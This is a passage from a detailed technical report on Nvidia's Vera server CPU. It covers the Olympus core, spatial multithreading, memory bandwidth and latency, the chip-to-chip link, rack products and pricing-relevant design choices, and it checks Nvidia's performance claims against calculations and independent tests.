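Operations then go to the execution units. ServeTheHome counts 18 pipes: eight for integers and branches, six for vectors and floating-point numbers, and four for loads, two of which also handle stores. NVIDIA's manual shows that two of the eight integer units can also multiply and divide. The white paper lists "eight simple integer ALUs, two complex ALUs", which looks like ten units, but the two complex ALUs are among the eight.

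An addition takes one cycle, a multiplication two, and a division between 5 and 20. A load takes four cycles even when the data is in the nearest cache. If the interpreter follows five pointers in a row, it needs at least 20 cycles, enough time to decode 200 instructions. A wide core helps with this sort of code only if it can execute other instructions during the wait, so reordering and value prediction matter as much as the decoder's width.

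Finally, the core retires completed instructions in their original order, making their results permanent. If a branch or value prediction was wrong, the core discards the affected instructions before they retire and executes the correct ones.

### Is it 1.5 times Grace?

The claimed IPC gain of Olympus over Grace varies in strength by source. In March 2026, ServeTheHome described 1.5 times Grace's IPC as a target. The white paper presents that figure as fact, without naming the programs it is based on. In a technical post, Nvidia puts the gain at "up to 50%".

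The comparison is fair, at least in principle, because both chips use the Arm instruction set and can run much the same compiled code. The claim that Vera is 50% faster than x86 processors is separate, although TechSpot presents it as a restatement of this comparison.

In independent tests, Phoronix, a website that tests Linux hardware, found the 88-core Vera 63% faster overall than the 72-core Grace, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reports. Adjusted for the number of cores, Vera is about 33% faster per core. That may understate the improvement, because some programs don't use every core. The figure also includes any change in clock speed and the effect of Vera's faster memory, so it isn't a measurement of IPC. As a rough check, it fits "up to 50%" better than it fits a general gain of 50%.

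### Fetching graph data early

When the data a core needs isn't in its caches, loading it from main memory can take hundreds of cycles. Prefetchers reduce these waits by loading data before the program uses it. An ordinary prefetcher looks for regular patterns, such as a program reading a list from beginning to end.

Graphs, in the sense of items joined by links, break this pattern. PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, has to look up the score of every page linked to a given page. The computer might store the links as a list of page numbers and the scores in a separate table, so that the program repeatedly reads

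score[link[i]]

The list of links is easy to prefetch because the program reads it in order. The scores are scattered through the table, and the core can't calculate the address of a score until it has read the page number.

Olympus has a prefetcher for this two-step pattern. It learns how the values in one list determine the addresses of the next loads. It then uses the list's values to calculate the addresses the program will need, and loads the scores early. ServeTheHome's Ryan Smith knew of no similar prefetcher from AMD or Intel, though academic researchers had discussed the idea for years.

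Nvidia reports that Vera traverses graphs 2.6 times as fast as AMD's Epyc, but Vera also has far more memory bandwidth, and Nvidia does not separate the effect of the prefetcher from that of the bandwidth. The company expects the prefetcher to help agents with tasks such as searching indexes and following dependencies between pieces of code. The benefit will depend on how a program stores its data. In a linked list, each item contains the address of the next one, so the prefetcher has no separate list of future addresses to read. Many of the pointers in a Python program are more like those in a linked list than like PageRank.

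### Vector units and FP8

A vector unit applies one instruction to several numbers at once. Olympus has six, two more than Grace's core, and each handles 128 bits at a time, enough for four 32-bit numbers or sixteen 8-bit ones. The units use SVE2, Arm's set of vector instructions, and Nvidia suggests using them for compression, encryption, analytics and preparing data for AI models.

They also support FP8, a format that stores a floating-point number in 8 bits. AI models can often store their weights at this low precision with little loss of quality. FP8 weights take half the memory of weights in BF16, a common 16-bit format, so the CPU has half as much data to move.

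A program that already uses the core's BF16 matrix instructions gains no peak arithmetic speed by switching to FP8. According to NVIDIA's manual, a core can start six FP8 dot products per cycle, each with 16 multiplications and 16 additions, for a total of 192 operations. The limit for BF16 matrix instructions is also six per cycle, and each does the same amount of arithmetic.

Together, the 88 cores can do 16,896 FP8 operations per cycle. At an assumed clock of 3.5 GHz, this comes to about 59 trillion per second. Nvidia rates the H100, its data center GPU from 2022, at nearly 2,000 trillion per second.

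The consequences differ between the two stages of running a language model. Reading a 10,000-token prompt with a model of 8 billion parameters takes about 160 trillion operations, which would take Vera at least 2.7 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for the H100. Generating the reply depends more on memory, because the processor must read all the weights for each new token. In FP8 the weights take up 8 GB, so Vera's memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second limits a single conversation to 150 tokens per second, which is fast enough to be useful. A model with 70 billion parameters could reach at most 17 tokens per second.

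Olympus can run small models at a reasonable speed, especially with short prompts, but it can't replace a GPU for large models or long conversations. The manual lists no instructions from SME, Arm's extension for large matrix operations, whereas Intel has included a dedicated matrix unit in its Xeons since 2023. As ServeTheHome points out, ordinary vector work benefits from the six vector units only if a program keeps them busy, and interpreters rarely do.

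### Spatial multithreading

Intel and AMD run two threads on one core with simultaneous multithreading (SMT), and Nvidia calls its own version spatial multithreading.

An ordinary SMT core works on both threads in the same cycle, with some units executing instructions from one thread while others execute those from the other. The threads compete for many of these units, and a busy thread can take those the other isn't using. Press accounts of the difference are often misleading. Both Tom's Hardware and TechSpot describe ordinary SMT as time-slicing, in which the two threads take turns using the core. Nvidia encourages this impression by using the phrase "opportunistic time-sharing" in its white paper.

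Olympus gives each thread a fixed share instead. The manual shows how the limits change.

| Maximum per cycle | One thread running | Each of two threads |
|---|---|---|
| Operations sent for execution | 10 | 5 |
| Simple integer operations | 8 | 4 |
| Vector additions | 6 | 3 |
| Loads | 4 | 2 |
| Stores | 2 | 1 |
| SHA-256 hashing instructions | 1 | 1 |

Hashing doesn't slow down because each thread has its own unit for it. A lone thread can't borrow the other one.

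The contrast with x86 is less sharp than Nvidia's marketing suggests, since x86 cores also divide some resources between threads. According to a reader's comment under the Tom's Hardware article, each thread in a Zen 5 core has its own decoder, and the core limits how much of some shared resources one thread can take from the other.

Nvidia also does not fully explain how an Olympus core divides its resources between threads. Each core has one 96 KB data cache and one 2 MB second-level cache. The white paper does not describe a fixed share of either cache for each thread, or specify how the core divides its branch predictor or reorder buffer. The threads share the third-level cache and memory with the rest of the chip.

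#### When the other thread is idle

If only one thread is running, it gets the whole core. Nvidia also describes an intermediate case in which one thread does the main work at high speed while the other handles small jobs such as logging and network traffic. Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether the main thread could use spare resources in this case.

The manual suggests it mostly can't, because the lower limits apply whenever two threads are running. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) likewise describes the core as "statically partitioned". The main thread would then lose half its maximum each time the other woke up, and regain it when the other went to sleep. The manual doesn't specify how quickly the core makes this change, or whether a thread waiting for memory still counts as running.

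Halving the limits doesn't necessarily halve the speed, because few programs come close to ten instructions per cycle. Suppose a thread averages 3 instructions per cycle when it has the core to itself and 2.2 when it has half. Two such threads would together complete 4.4 per cycle, so the core would do 47% more work while each thread ran 27% slower. An operator would run one thread per core to get the quickest answers, or two to get the most work from the chip.

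Fixed shares make a thread's speed less dependent on its neighbor. In ordinary SMT, a thread may slow down when its neighbor gets busy. The disadvantage of fixed shares is that when one thread is waiting for memory, the other can't use the first thread's units. Nvidia told the Hot Chips audience that its method performs as well as ordinary SMT overall, but ServeTheHome's report includes no measurements to support this.

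#### Problems under Linux

Half a core is much weaker than a whole one, so the operating system has to place threads carefully. In March 2026, Nvidia engineers found that demanding CPU programs could run at about half their proper speed on Vera, according to a summary of Phoronix's reporting, *Linux Patches Posted To Fix ~2x Performance Drop For CPU Workloads*.

Righi's *Prefer fully-idle SMT cores in asym-capacity idle selection* (2026), a proposed change to Linux by an Nvidia engineer, explains the cause. Vera reports slightly different top speeds for its cores, and on such chips Linux preferred the fastest available core without checking whether its other thread was busy. It could therefore put two demanding threads on one core while another core was idle. The change makes Linux look for a completely idle core first.

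A further change in July, Righi's *Stabilize idle SMT core selection with asym-capacity*, made a matrix calculation with 88 threads 23% faster but made no difference to a web server test that kept all 176 threads busy. In the discussion that followed, Righi reported that running one thread per core was substantially faster on the first of each core's two threads than on the second, although Vera's firmware described them as equal. He called this a "surprising asymmetry" and had not found the reason. The two threads evidently weren't interchangeable on the machine he tested, which weakens Nvidia's promise of predictable speed until Linux or the firmware allows for the difference.

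#### Sharing a core between customers

NVIDIA recommends spatial multithreading for data centers that run jobs for many customers at once. Its fixed shares should stop one customer's job from taking execution units from another's. They offer less protection against a job that fills the shared caches or uses a lot of memory bandwidth. Vera has separate controls for dividing the third-level cache and memory bandwidth between jobs.

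Predictable speed also does not ensure security. Two threads that share a cache can affect how long each takes to read data, and attackers have used such timing differences on other processors to infer secrets. Nvidia's claims for spatial multithreading concern performance, and the company relies on other features, such as separate encryption keys for each virtual machine, to protect customers' data. A cautious cloud provider can give both threads of a core to the same customer, but then a chip can hold at most 88 customers instead of 176.

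## The memory system and the links between cores

On a busy server, all 88 of Vera's cores may be waiting for data from the same memory, and a faster core doesn't help during that wait. Nvidia addressed this by putting every core on one piece of silicon and using LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory first made for phones. As a result, each core has more memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can move per second) than a core in most x86 server chips. The tradeoff is that Vera has fewer cores and holds less memory than the largest Epycs. xpu.pub's *Nvidia Vera’s High-Bandwidth Architecture Targets the Agentic-AI Era* (2026) argues that this part of the design, not the Olympus core, sets Vera apart.

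### From the core to memory

When a core doesn't find data in its small first-level cache, it checks its second-level (L2) cache, which holds 2 MB, twice as much as in Grace. Finding data there takes about 10 clock cycles, according to the Nvidia white paper in GamesBeat.

If the data isn't there either, the request goes onto the Scalable Coherency Fabric, the network that connects the cores to the shared cache, to memory and to each other. According to ServeTheHome, the fabric has four quadrants, each with a central switch, two clusters of 11 cores and two 20.5 MB blocks of third-level (L3) cache. The eight blocks add up to 164 MB, and all 88 cores share them as a single cache. The block that might hold the data may therefore be in another quadrant, in which case the switches pass the request to it.

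If the L3 cache doesn't have the data, a second switch sends the request to a memory controller on a small separate chip beside the cores. The controller reads the data from one of the memory modules and sends it back over the fabric.

The fabric also keeps the caches coherent, so no core goes on using an old copy of data that another core has changed. For every pair of cores, Nvidia measured how long the fabric takes to bring one core data that the other has just written. ServeTheHome reads Nvidia's chart as showing that most pairs need no more than 40 nanoseconds and only about six need more than 80. Tom's Hardware points out that on AMD's Epyc 9755, which Nvidia used for comparison, transfers within a cluster of cores are slightly faster than on Vera, but those between distant cores are much slower.

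NVIDIA describes every core as the same "practical distance" from the other cores, caches, memory and networking. That is roughly true of the caches and memory but less so of networking, because only two of the four quadrants connect directly to Vera's single input/output (I/O) chiplet. Requests from the other two quadrants need an extra step to reach a network card.

Vera has a small L3 cache compared with its rivals. AMD lists 384 MB for the 192-core Epyc 9965, but splits it among 12 dies, so each group of 16 cores has its own 32 MB. One core working through 100 MB of data can keep all of it in Vera's L3 cache but only about a third in the Epyc's. When every core is busy with separate work, the two chips have nearly the same amount of L3 cache per core, 1.9 MB on Vera and 2 MB on the Epyc.

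### What 3.4 TB/s measures

Nvidia lists the fabric's bisection bandwidth as 3.4 TB/s. Bisection bandwidth is the most data that two equal halves of a network can exchange per second. It equals the total capacity of the links between the halves. If the network can be halved in several ways, the division with the least capacity counts.

If all the cores together read from memory at the full 1.2 TB/s, and their data is spread evenly around the chip, about half of it, or 0.6 TB/s, has to cross the middle. That leaves most of the fabric's capacity for L3 traffic and transfers between cores. The extra capacity is most useful in a GPU system, where data moving between the CPU's memory and the GPU also has to pass through the fabric, as xpu.pub explains.

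Nvidia more than doubled the memory bandwidth from Grace to Vera but raised the bandwidth of the fabric that links the cores by only 6%, from Grace's 3.2 TB/s. Because Vera has more cores, the fabric's bandwidth per core fell from 44 to 39 GB/s. xpu.pub infers that Nvidia kept the connections the same width and ran them at a slightly higher clock speed.

The same article puts the bisection bandwidth of the central die in an Epyc at about 563 GB/s, a sixth of Vera's. This rough estimate leaves out traffic that stays within each of the Epyc's compute dies. The difference would affect few programs, because it matters when many threads constantly exchange data, and most programs that move a lot of data run short of memory bandwidth first. Separate sandboxes exchange little data, so for Nvidia's main use the fabric only has to be fast enough to keep up with the memory.

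### One die or several

Vera's cores and L3 cache are all on one compute die, but Nvidia put the memory controllers and I/O circuits on separate chiplets around it. AMD and Intel, unlike Nvidia, also divide the cores among several dies.

On an Epyc, data sent between cores on different dies has to pass through a central I/O die, and so does the reply. Nvidia calls the added delay and limited bandwidth of these crossings the "chiplet tax". For ordinary memory requests, the tax is smaller than the name suggests, because both designs send a request across one boundary, from the compute die to the die with the memory controller. Vera has a clearer advantage in L3 hits and transfers between cores, which stay on its compute die. xpu.pub doubts that the added delay of chiplets affects most applications.

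Nvidia also expects the single die to simplify programming. Large servers often have non-uniform memory access (NUMA), where a core reaches some parts of memory faster than others. The operating system groups cores with their nearest memory into NUMA domains and tries to keep each program within one. A two-socket Vera server has two domains, one per CPU. Nvidia contrasts this with "as many as 32" in a two-socket x86 server, but that is an extreme setting. Epyc servers let the operator choose the number of domains and can present each CPU as one.

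Chiplets have large advantages in manufacturing. Every silicon wafer has some defects, and a big die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 90% of dies measuring 1 cm² would be perfect, but only 45% of dies measuring 8 cm². A manufacturer that tests small dies before packaging them throws away far less silicon. (These numbers are an illustration and not Nvidia's.) The real gap is narrower, because chipmakers build in spare cores and sell partly defective dies as cheaper models. Nvidia can use spare cores, but it has no cheaper model of Vera to sell.

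A single die also limits the number of cores. A standard lithography machine, which prints the circuits, can expose only about 8.6 cm² at a time, and a die normally has to fit within that area. AMD gets past this limit by combining several dies in one processor, reaching 192 cores in the Epyc 9965 and 256 in its next generation, Venice. It can also build a range of processors from the same few die designs.

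Chiplets also let a company use different manufacturing processes in one package. AMD's Venice slides (2026) list both 2 nm and 6 nm silicon. The newest processes are expensive and improve cores much more than I/O circuits, so it makes sense to put the I/O on an older one. Nvidia could do the same with its separate memory and I/O chiplets.

Shrout says chiplets have historically kept costs down but reduced bandwidth and increased latency. Nvidia could avoid this tradeoff because it wanted only 88 cores. AMD's approach is better for a cloud company that wants as many virtual machines per socket as possible.

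### Where the 1.2 TB/s comes from

Peak memory bandwidth is the width of the connection to memory multiplied by the number of transfers per second. Vera has eight memory modules, and each has a 128-bit connection. Together they are 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes, wide. At 9,600 million transfers per second,

128 bytes × 9,600 million = 1,229 GB/s

which Nvidia rounds to 1.2 TB/s. Divided among 88 cores, it comes to 14 GB/s each.

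The Epycs and Xeons that Vera competes with have 12 64-bit memory channels, so they move 96 bytes per transfer. AMD says all Epycs in the current 9005 series support DDR5 memory at 6,400 million transfers per second, which gives a bandwidth of 614 GB/s. Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists the same figure, but Tom's Hardware lists 576 GB/s, which corresponds to 6,000 million transfers per second. Intel's Xeon 6980P can use either ordinary DDR5 or MRDIMMs, faster modules that combine the output of two sets of memory chips. *AMD 5th Gen EPYC Turin CPUs vs. Intel Xeon 6980P Benchmarks* includes results for the Xeon at 6,400 and at 8,800 million transfers per second.

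| Processor | Cores | Million transfers per second | Peak bandwidth, GB/s | GB/s per core | Vera's lead per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 88 | 9,600 | 1,229 | 14.0 | |
| Epyc 9965 | 192 | 6,400 | 614 | 3.2 | 4.4× |
| Xeon 6980P, DDR5 | 128 | 6,400 | 614 | 4.8 | 2.9× |
| Xeon 6980P, MRDIMM | 128 | 8,800 | 845 | 6.6 | 2.1× |
| Epyc 9575F | 64 | 6,400 | 614 | 9.6 | 1.5× |

NVIDIA advertises three times the bandwidth per core of "the leading x86 CPUs with DDR5". That is right for chips with 128 cores, but too low for the Epyc 9965 and twice the true figure for the Epyc 9575F. The 9575F is arguably the fairest comparison because, like Vera, it is meant for buyers who care about high speed per core. Vera has twice the total bandwidth of the 9575F, but most of the extra bandwidth serves its 24 additional cores.

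Bandwidth per core is the average each core gets when all of them are reading from memory at once. When some cores are idle, the others can use more than this average.

Vera's lead in total bandwidth may not last long. AMD's Venice has 16 channels and supports MRDIMMs at 12,800 million transfers per second, which comes to 1,638 GB/s. With 256 cores, that is 6.4 GB/s per core, but a 64-core Venice with the same memory would have 25.6 GB/s per core, nearly twice as much as Vera.

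### Latency under load

Latency is the time between a request and its answer. It depends on the distance the signal has to travel and on the memory itself, and on a busy chip requests also have to queue. If requests arrive at random, the average wait in a simple queue is proportional to u / (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. Raising use from 50% to 90% of capacity therefore makes the average wait nine times as long.

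Extra bandwidth therefore shortens waits even when traffic is well below a chip's limit. Traffic of 350 GB/s uses 28% of Vera's bandwidth but 57% of the bandwidth of a 614 GB/s chip. The formula implies that requests would queue more than three times as long on the second chip, other things being equal.

Nvidia's own measurements show a bigger difference. Shrout describes an Nvidia chart in which the bandwidth of chiplet designs levels off just below 400 GB/s, while Vera's keeps rising. Nvidia says Vera's peak latency under load is up to 40% lower than that of x86 chips. It also reports that Vera delivered 12.7 GB/s per core, compared with 3.1 GB/s for a competing x86 CPU.

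The numbers are consistent if the competitor was the 128-core Epyc 9755, which Nvidia used for other tests in its white paper. The Epyc would have delivered 397 GB/s in total, or 65% of its theoretical peak, and Vera 1,118 GB/s, or 91%. Phoronix also measured about 90% for Vera in an independent test. Per core, Vera would then have 4.1 times the Epyc's measured bandwidth, compared with 2.9 times its theoretical bandwidth. Vera's total measured bandwidth would be 2.8 times the Epyc's, a little less than the "more than 3x" that Nvidia claims in the white paper.

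The share of a chip's bandwidth that a test can reach depends on the test's mix of reads and writes and on how it places its threads, so a different test of the Epyc could give a different result from Nvidia's 65% for x86. The 40% figure is for the worst latency under heavy load. It does not cover lightly loaded servers, where LPDDR memory usually has higher latency than DDR5.

Prime Intellect's *Leveraging NVIDIA to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* (2026) broadly supports Nvidia's account. The company, which runs sandboxes for AI training, compared Vera with an AMD chip based on Zen 5 cores. Vera reached its full bandwidth with relatively few cores active, and its latency stayed low as the load increased. Prime Intellect expects 10 to 60 sandboxes on a production machine to be using memory at any moment, and it found Vera ahead throughout that range. The company is an Nvidia partner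 and wrote the post to promote their collaboration, but it published the test program, so others can check the result.

These advantages appear when many jobs run together. They may help a single agent very little, since faster memory made almost no difference in the desktop test by Adiletta and colleagues.

### Power

LPDDR5X needs less energy than DDR5 to move each bit. The modules also sit close to the processor, and the short wires help the memory run at high speed. Estimates of the energy saving vary, even in Nvidia's publications. An Nvidia technical post puts Vera's memory at less than 30 watts in typical use, compared with well over 100 for DDR5. The white paper gives 30 to 40 watts for a full set of modules, and more than 200 for some servers filled with MRDIMMs.

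Phoronix tested a Vera with 768 GB of memory. HotHardware puts that memory's power at 50 watts, while NVIDIA puts it at less than 30 watts for the same test. One figure may be a maximum and the other an average.

Vera's memory would save a worthwhile amount of power even if it drew 50 watts. Assuming DDR5 draws 100 watts, the saving would be 50 watts per CPU, or 12.8 kilowatts across Nvidia's rack of 256 CPUs. If Vera's memory drew 30 watts, the rack would save 17.9 kilowatts. The difference is less dramatic for one processor and its memory combined. A 450-watt Vera with 50 watts of memory would draw 500 watts, compared with 600 watts for a 500-watt Epyc 9965 with 100 watts of memory.

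Nvidia also claims that Vera delivers five times the bandwidth per watt of memory power. That ratio is consistent with memory drawing 40 watts for Vera and 100 watts for an Epyc. With HotHardware's figure of 50 watts for Vera, the ratio would be four.

### Capacity, modules and repair

Vera can have at most 1.5 TB of memory. An Epyc 9005 processor can have 6 TB, according to the memory vendor Kingston. That takes 24 modules of 256 GB, two per channel, and Supermicro lists the full speed of 6,400 MT/s only for one module per channel. With one 256 GB module on each of its 12 channels, the Epyc would have 3 TB, twice Vera's maximum.

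The limit matters for a large database that has to stay in memory. The comparison is closer for sandboxes, because the Epyc 9965 shares its memory among more cores. Vera has at most 17 GB per core, while the Epyc has at most 16 GB with 12 modules or 32 GB with 24. *AgentCgroup* found that memory was the main limit on how many coding agents fit on a machine, so an operator who wants to run as many as possible may prefer the Epyc with all its slots full.

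Vera can add memory through CXL, a standard for attaching memory over the kind of connection that network and graphics cards use. Sixteen lanes of that connection carry about 128 GB/s in each direction, a tenth of the bandwidth of Vera's own memory, so CXL is better suited to data that programs rarely use.

Grace's LPDDR5X was soldered in place, so a faulty memory chip could mean replacing the whole board. Vera uses small removable modules called SOCAMM2. The ability to replace the memory is new, but Grace had already brought low-power memory into the data center, contrary to Nvidia's claim that these modules do so "for the first time." Owners can choose capacities from 256 GB to 1.5 TB and buy from more than one supplier, but they can't reuse DDR5 modules from their other servers. The eight modules take up the full width of the memory connection, so adding memory means swapping modules for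 larger ones rather than filling empty slots.

xpu.pub considers Vera less suitable for companies' own server rooms because of its unfamiliar memory. AMD evidently sees some merit in the idea, since Wccftech's *AMD EPYC Verano CPUs Will Support LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 Memory* reports that an Epyc planned for AI racks will use the same modules. xpu.pub dates that chip to 2027.

Servers need more protection against memory errors than phones do. Vera's memory uses error-correcting code, which stores extra bits with the data so that the controller can find and fix small errors. If a location fails permanently, the system can replace it with a spare inside the memory chip. When an error is too large to correct, the operating system can stop using the affected page, a small block of memory. The controller can also redirect traffic away from a failing channel. These features cover the usual kinds of failure,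 but SOCAMM2 doesn't yet have DDR5's long record in servers.

### The chip-to-chip link

Vera can connect to a Rubin GPU or a second Vera through a link called NVLink-C2C. Nvidia rates the link at 1.8 TB/s in total, or 900 GB/s in each direction. A 16-lane PCIe 6 slot, the standard connection for a graphics card, carries about 128 GB/s in each direction.

The link is coherent, like the fabric inside the chip. A GPU can read and write the CPU's memory directly, without software copying the data first. This is useful when a GPU runs out of room for its KV cache and moves part of it to the CPU's memory. The GPU can then read it back at up to 900 GB/s, nearly three quarters of the bandwidth of Vera's memory.

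None of this helps a buyer of standalone CPUs. In a one-socket server without a GPU, the link has nothing to connect to. Some GPU servers don't use it for their GPUs either, such as Nvidia's eight-GPU design, where the Vera host connects to the Rubin GPUs over PCIe.

In a two-socket server, the link joins the two Veras into one machine with 176 cores, up to 3 TB of memory and 2.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Xeons and Epycs also have coherent links between sockets, so Vera's advantage is mainly speed. If a large database spread its data evenly over both CPUs' memory and read it as fast as possible, each CPU would take in 1.2 TB/s, half of it from the other CPU's memory. The link would carry 0.6 TB/s in each direction, well below its limit of 0.9 TB/s, so the database could use nearly all the memory bandwidth without careful placement of its data. Sandboxes need the link much less, because each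 one is small enough to run on a single CPU with its data in that CPU's own memory.

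## How Vera is sold and what software it runs

Customers can buy Vera without a GPU in an ordinary server, a liquid-cooled rack of 256 CPUs, or a rack of 192 CPUs for scientific computing, or they can rent it from a cloud company. All of these options use the same 88-core chip, the only Vera model Nvidia makes, and need software compiled for Arm.

| Form | CPUs | Cores | Most memory | CPU power at 450 W each | Status in early December 2026 |
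|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-socket server | 2 | 176 | 3 TB | 0.9 kW | Promised for the fall, few signs of general sale |
| Vera CPU Rack | 256 | 22,528 | 384 TB | 115 kW | Available |
| Scientific rack | 192 | 16,896 | 288 TB | 86 kW | Due in early 2027 |

### Ordinary servers

The two-socket, air-cooled server is the version for companies that run their own data centers. NVIDIA (2026) lists 18 manufacturers of Vera systems, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro. One-socket models and liquid cooling are also possible.

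HPE's Vera server is the ProLiant DL394 Gen12. Burke (2026) reports in *HPE's Big Nvidia Vera CPU Bet* that the company kept the iLO management system from its x86 servers, so administrators can monitor both kinds of server with the same tools. HPE sells the server as part of Private Cloud AI, a package for companies that want to run AI on their own premises.

Nvidia and HPE both promised these servers for the fall of 2026. On December 2, however, *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026) reported that Vera had so far been available only in rack-scale systems. Nvidia had already delivered some individual servers to AI developers in May, so the most likely explanation is that manufacturers had working servers by December but few that an ordinary customer could buy. The research firm SemiAnalysis had said in June that most chips would go into large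 racks first and that two-processor servers would follow, according to Reuters' *Nvidia begins Vera CPU sales pitch to Chinese clients* (2026). A related line that adds Nvidia's RTX Pro GPUs is due in the first half of 2027.

### The rack of 256 CPUs

The Vera CPU Rack is a cabinet that arrives complete with processors, networking and liquid cooling. The totals follow from the figures for one chip:

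- 256 × 88 cores = 22,528 cores, or 45,056 threads
- 256 × 1.5 TB = 384 TB of memory
- 256 × 450 W = 115.2 kW for the CPUs

NVIDIA lists "up to 400 TB" of memory, which looks like the same total rounded up, but recommends 200 TB, or about 768 GB per CPU and 8.7 GB per core. Memory prices were rising when the rack came out, so halving the memory also makes the rack much cheaper.

Nvidia claims that one rack can run more than 22,500 sandboxes at once, based on one sandbox per core. Nvidia explains elsewhere that a single core often runs a sandbox job from beginning to end. A rack could run more, because a sandbox has little to do while the model is writing. In the earlier example of an agent that spends 2 of every 5 seconds on the CPU, each core could in theory serve 2.5 agents, or 56,320 per rack. With 200 TB of memory, each agent would have 3.5 GB. In practice an operator would run well below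 that number to avoid queues.

At the earlier estimates of 30 to 50 watts per chip, memory adds 8 to 13 kW to the CPUs' power. Network cards, storage and power supply losses add more, but Nvidia's specifications don't include a total for the rack. AMD's 192-core Epyc 9965 would provide slightly more cores with 118 chips, at a combined TDP of 59 kW, about half that of the Vera CPUs. Each Vera core would therefore have to do much more work than an AMD core to match AMD's performance per watt, and performance tests are needed to show whether it does.

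The rack is very dense. It is 48U high, where 1U is the height of the thinnest standard server, about 4.4 cm. The same space filled with two-socket servers, each 2U high, would hold only 48 CPUs. Air can't easily carry more than 115 kW of heat out of one cabinet, so every part of the rack is liquid-cooled. Liquid cooling suits a data center that already has the pipes for Nvidia's GPU racks. But as Martin notes, companies often have limited space, cooling and power, so they are more likely to want air-cooled servers.

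Sources differ on the number of BlueField-4 data processing units (DPUs) in the rack. A DPU is a card with its own processor that takes over networking, storage and security work from the main CPUs. Tom's Hardware counted 74 in March, while Nvidia's specifications list 64 slots that can take one. The lower number is more plausible because it gives exactly one slot for every four CPUs.

### The rack for scientific computing

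The rack that Nvidia announced on November 16 has fewer CPUs and a different network. According to Nvidia, it holds 192 Veras in trays of eight, with about 300 TB of memory and 1,000 TB of storage. Each tray is 1U high, so the CPUs take up 24U. The chassis, power distribution and cooling come from the NVL72, Nvidia's main GPU rack, so a computing center that already has NVL72s can use the same spare parts.

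Nvidia chose InfiniBand for this rack and Ethernet for the other one because the CPUs work together differently. In a weather model, each processor typically calculates one region of the atmosphere, then exchanges values along the borders with its neighbors before the next time step. One late message can hold up the whole simulation. InfiniBand has very short delays, and the switches in Nvidia's version can also do some arithmetic, such as adding up numbers from all the processors as they pass through. Sandboxes rarely exchange data, so they gain little from these features.

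The standalone Vera is meant for programs that nobody has adapted to GPUs. Nvidia claims large gains over x86 on two such programs, based partly on projections. TecAdmin's *NVIDIA Vera CPU Platform* (2026) reports that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro plan to ship the racks from early 2027.

### Renting Vera

Oracle made standalone Vera servers generally available in its cloud in late October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs land in Oracle Cloud's multi-gigawatt deployment*. The servers are part of Oracle's Superclusters, large groups of connected machines for AI work. CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale were preparing similar offers. CoreWeave's *CPU Compute* advertises Vera next to Epyc and Xeon, all as "bare metal", meaning the customer gets a whole physical machine without the cloud company's virtualization software.

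Renting is the sensible way to start for many buyers, because they can run their programs on Vera for a few days and find out what breaks without buying anything.

Oracle also offers a server in which two 64-core Xeons host eight Rubin GPUs, although Nvidia has a design for the same machine with Vera as the host. The Xeon version has 4 TB of memory, more than two Veras can support. Oracle may have chosen Xeons partly for the extra memory and partly to run customers' x86 software.

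### One model with an adjustable power limit

Nvidia sells Vera in one version, with 88 cores, and lets the operator set its TDP between 250 and 450 watts. Intel and AMD sell their server chips in dozens of versions. AMD's current Epycs range from 8 to 192 cores, and buyers can also choose models with faster cores or lower power.

The decision stems from what Nvidia designed the chip to do. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says it’s ‘absurd’ to assume it predicted the agentic moment*, Ian Finder, who runs Nvidia's data center CPU business, said his team began by asking what kind of CPU would keep Nvidia's GPUs busy. He said nobody at Nvidia foresaw today's agents when work on Vera started four years ago. A company that builds its own GPU systems can choose one host CPU model for all of them.

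Nvidia has been fairly open that Vera does not suit every customer. Hannah Coutand, who leads Vera's marketing, said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia claims its Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost* (2026) that Vera "is not a general-purpose CPU" and that other chips are probably better for an ordinary web server. HPE's John Carter approves of this narrower focus. He told Burke that the industry had failed with Arm servers because it tried to target the whole market at once.

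#### What the power limit does

Lowering the limit makes the chip run more slowly when it is busy, but the loss of speed is smaller than the saving in power. A processor's switching power is roughly proportional to

voltage² × clock frequency

and a chip can run at a lower voltage when its clock is slower. If voltage and frequency fall together, power falls with the cube of the frequency. Cutting the power from 450 to 250 watts, or by 44%, would then lower the clock by only 18%. The real loss is probably bigger, because part of the chip's power doesn't depend on the clock speed of the cores, and Nvidia has not published speeds for the different settings.

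At 250 watts, the CPUs in the large rack would draw 64 kW. An operator with a fixed 115 kW could run 460 CPUs at that setting. Under the simple formula, they would do 48% more work than 256 CPUs at full power, though each task would take longer. This is useful for a data center that is short of electricity, but less so for anyone who bought Vera for its fast cores.

The setting is also a poor substitute for a smaller model. The owner of a storage server that needs only 16 cores would still have to pay for all 88. Users of commercial databases licensed by the core face the same problem, and often prefer a chip with a few very fast cores. AMD and Intel both make such chips.

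#### Spare cores

A die photo of Vera shows 91 cores, three more than the 88 Nvidia sells, according to Tom's Hardware. If a defect ruins one core, Nvidia can switch it off and still sell the chip with 88. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia must scrap any die with fewer than 88 working cores.

That waste may be very small. In the earlier example of an 8 cm² die with 0.1 defects per square centimeter, 45% of dies had no defects. Suppose that cores take up half the area, so that an average die has 0.4 defects in its cores. The chance of more than three is then under 0.1%, and the spare cores would save nearly every die whose defects were all in cores. The share of usable dies would rise to 67%. Most of the remaining losses would come from defects elsewhere on the die, and a cheaper model with fewer cores wouldn't rescue those unless the damaged part was also something Nvidia could turn off. (The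 defect rate and the areas are again illustrative.)

Chipmakers also sort chips by speed. Some dies reach higher clocks than others at the same power, and AMD and Intel can put the best ones into expensive models. Nvidia saves the cost of this sorting but can't charge extra for its best dies. It also has to set Vera's official speed low enough that nearly all dies can reach it.

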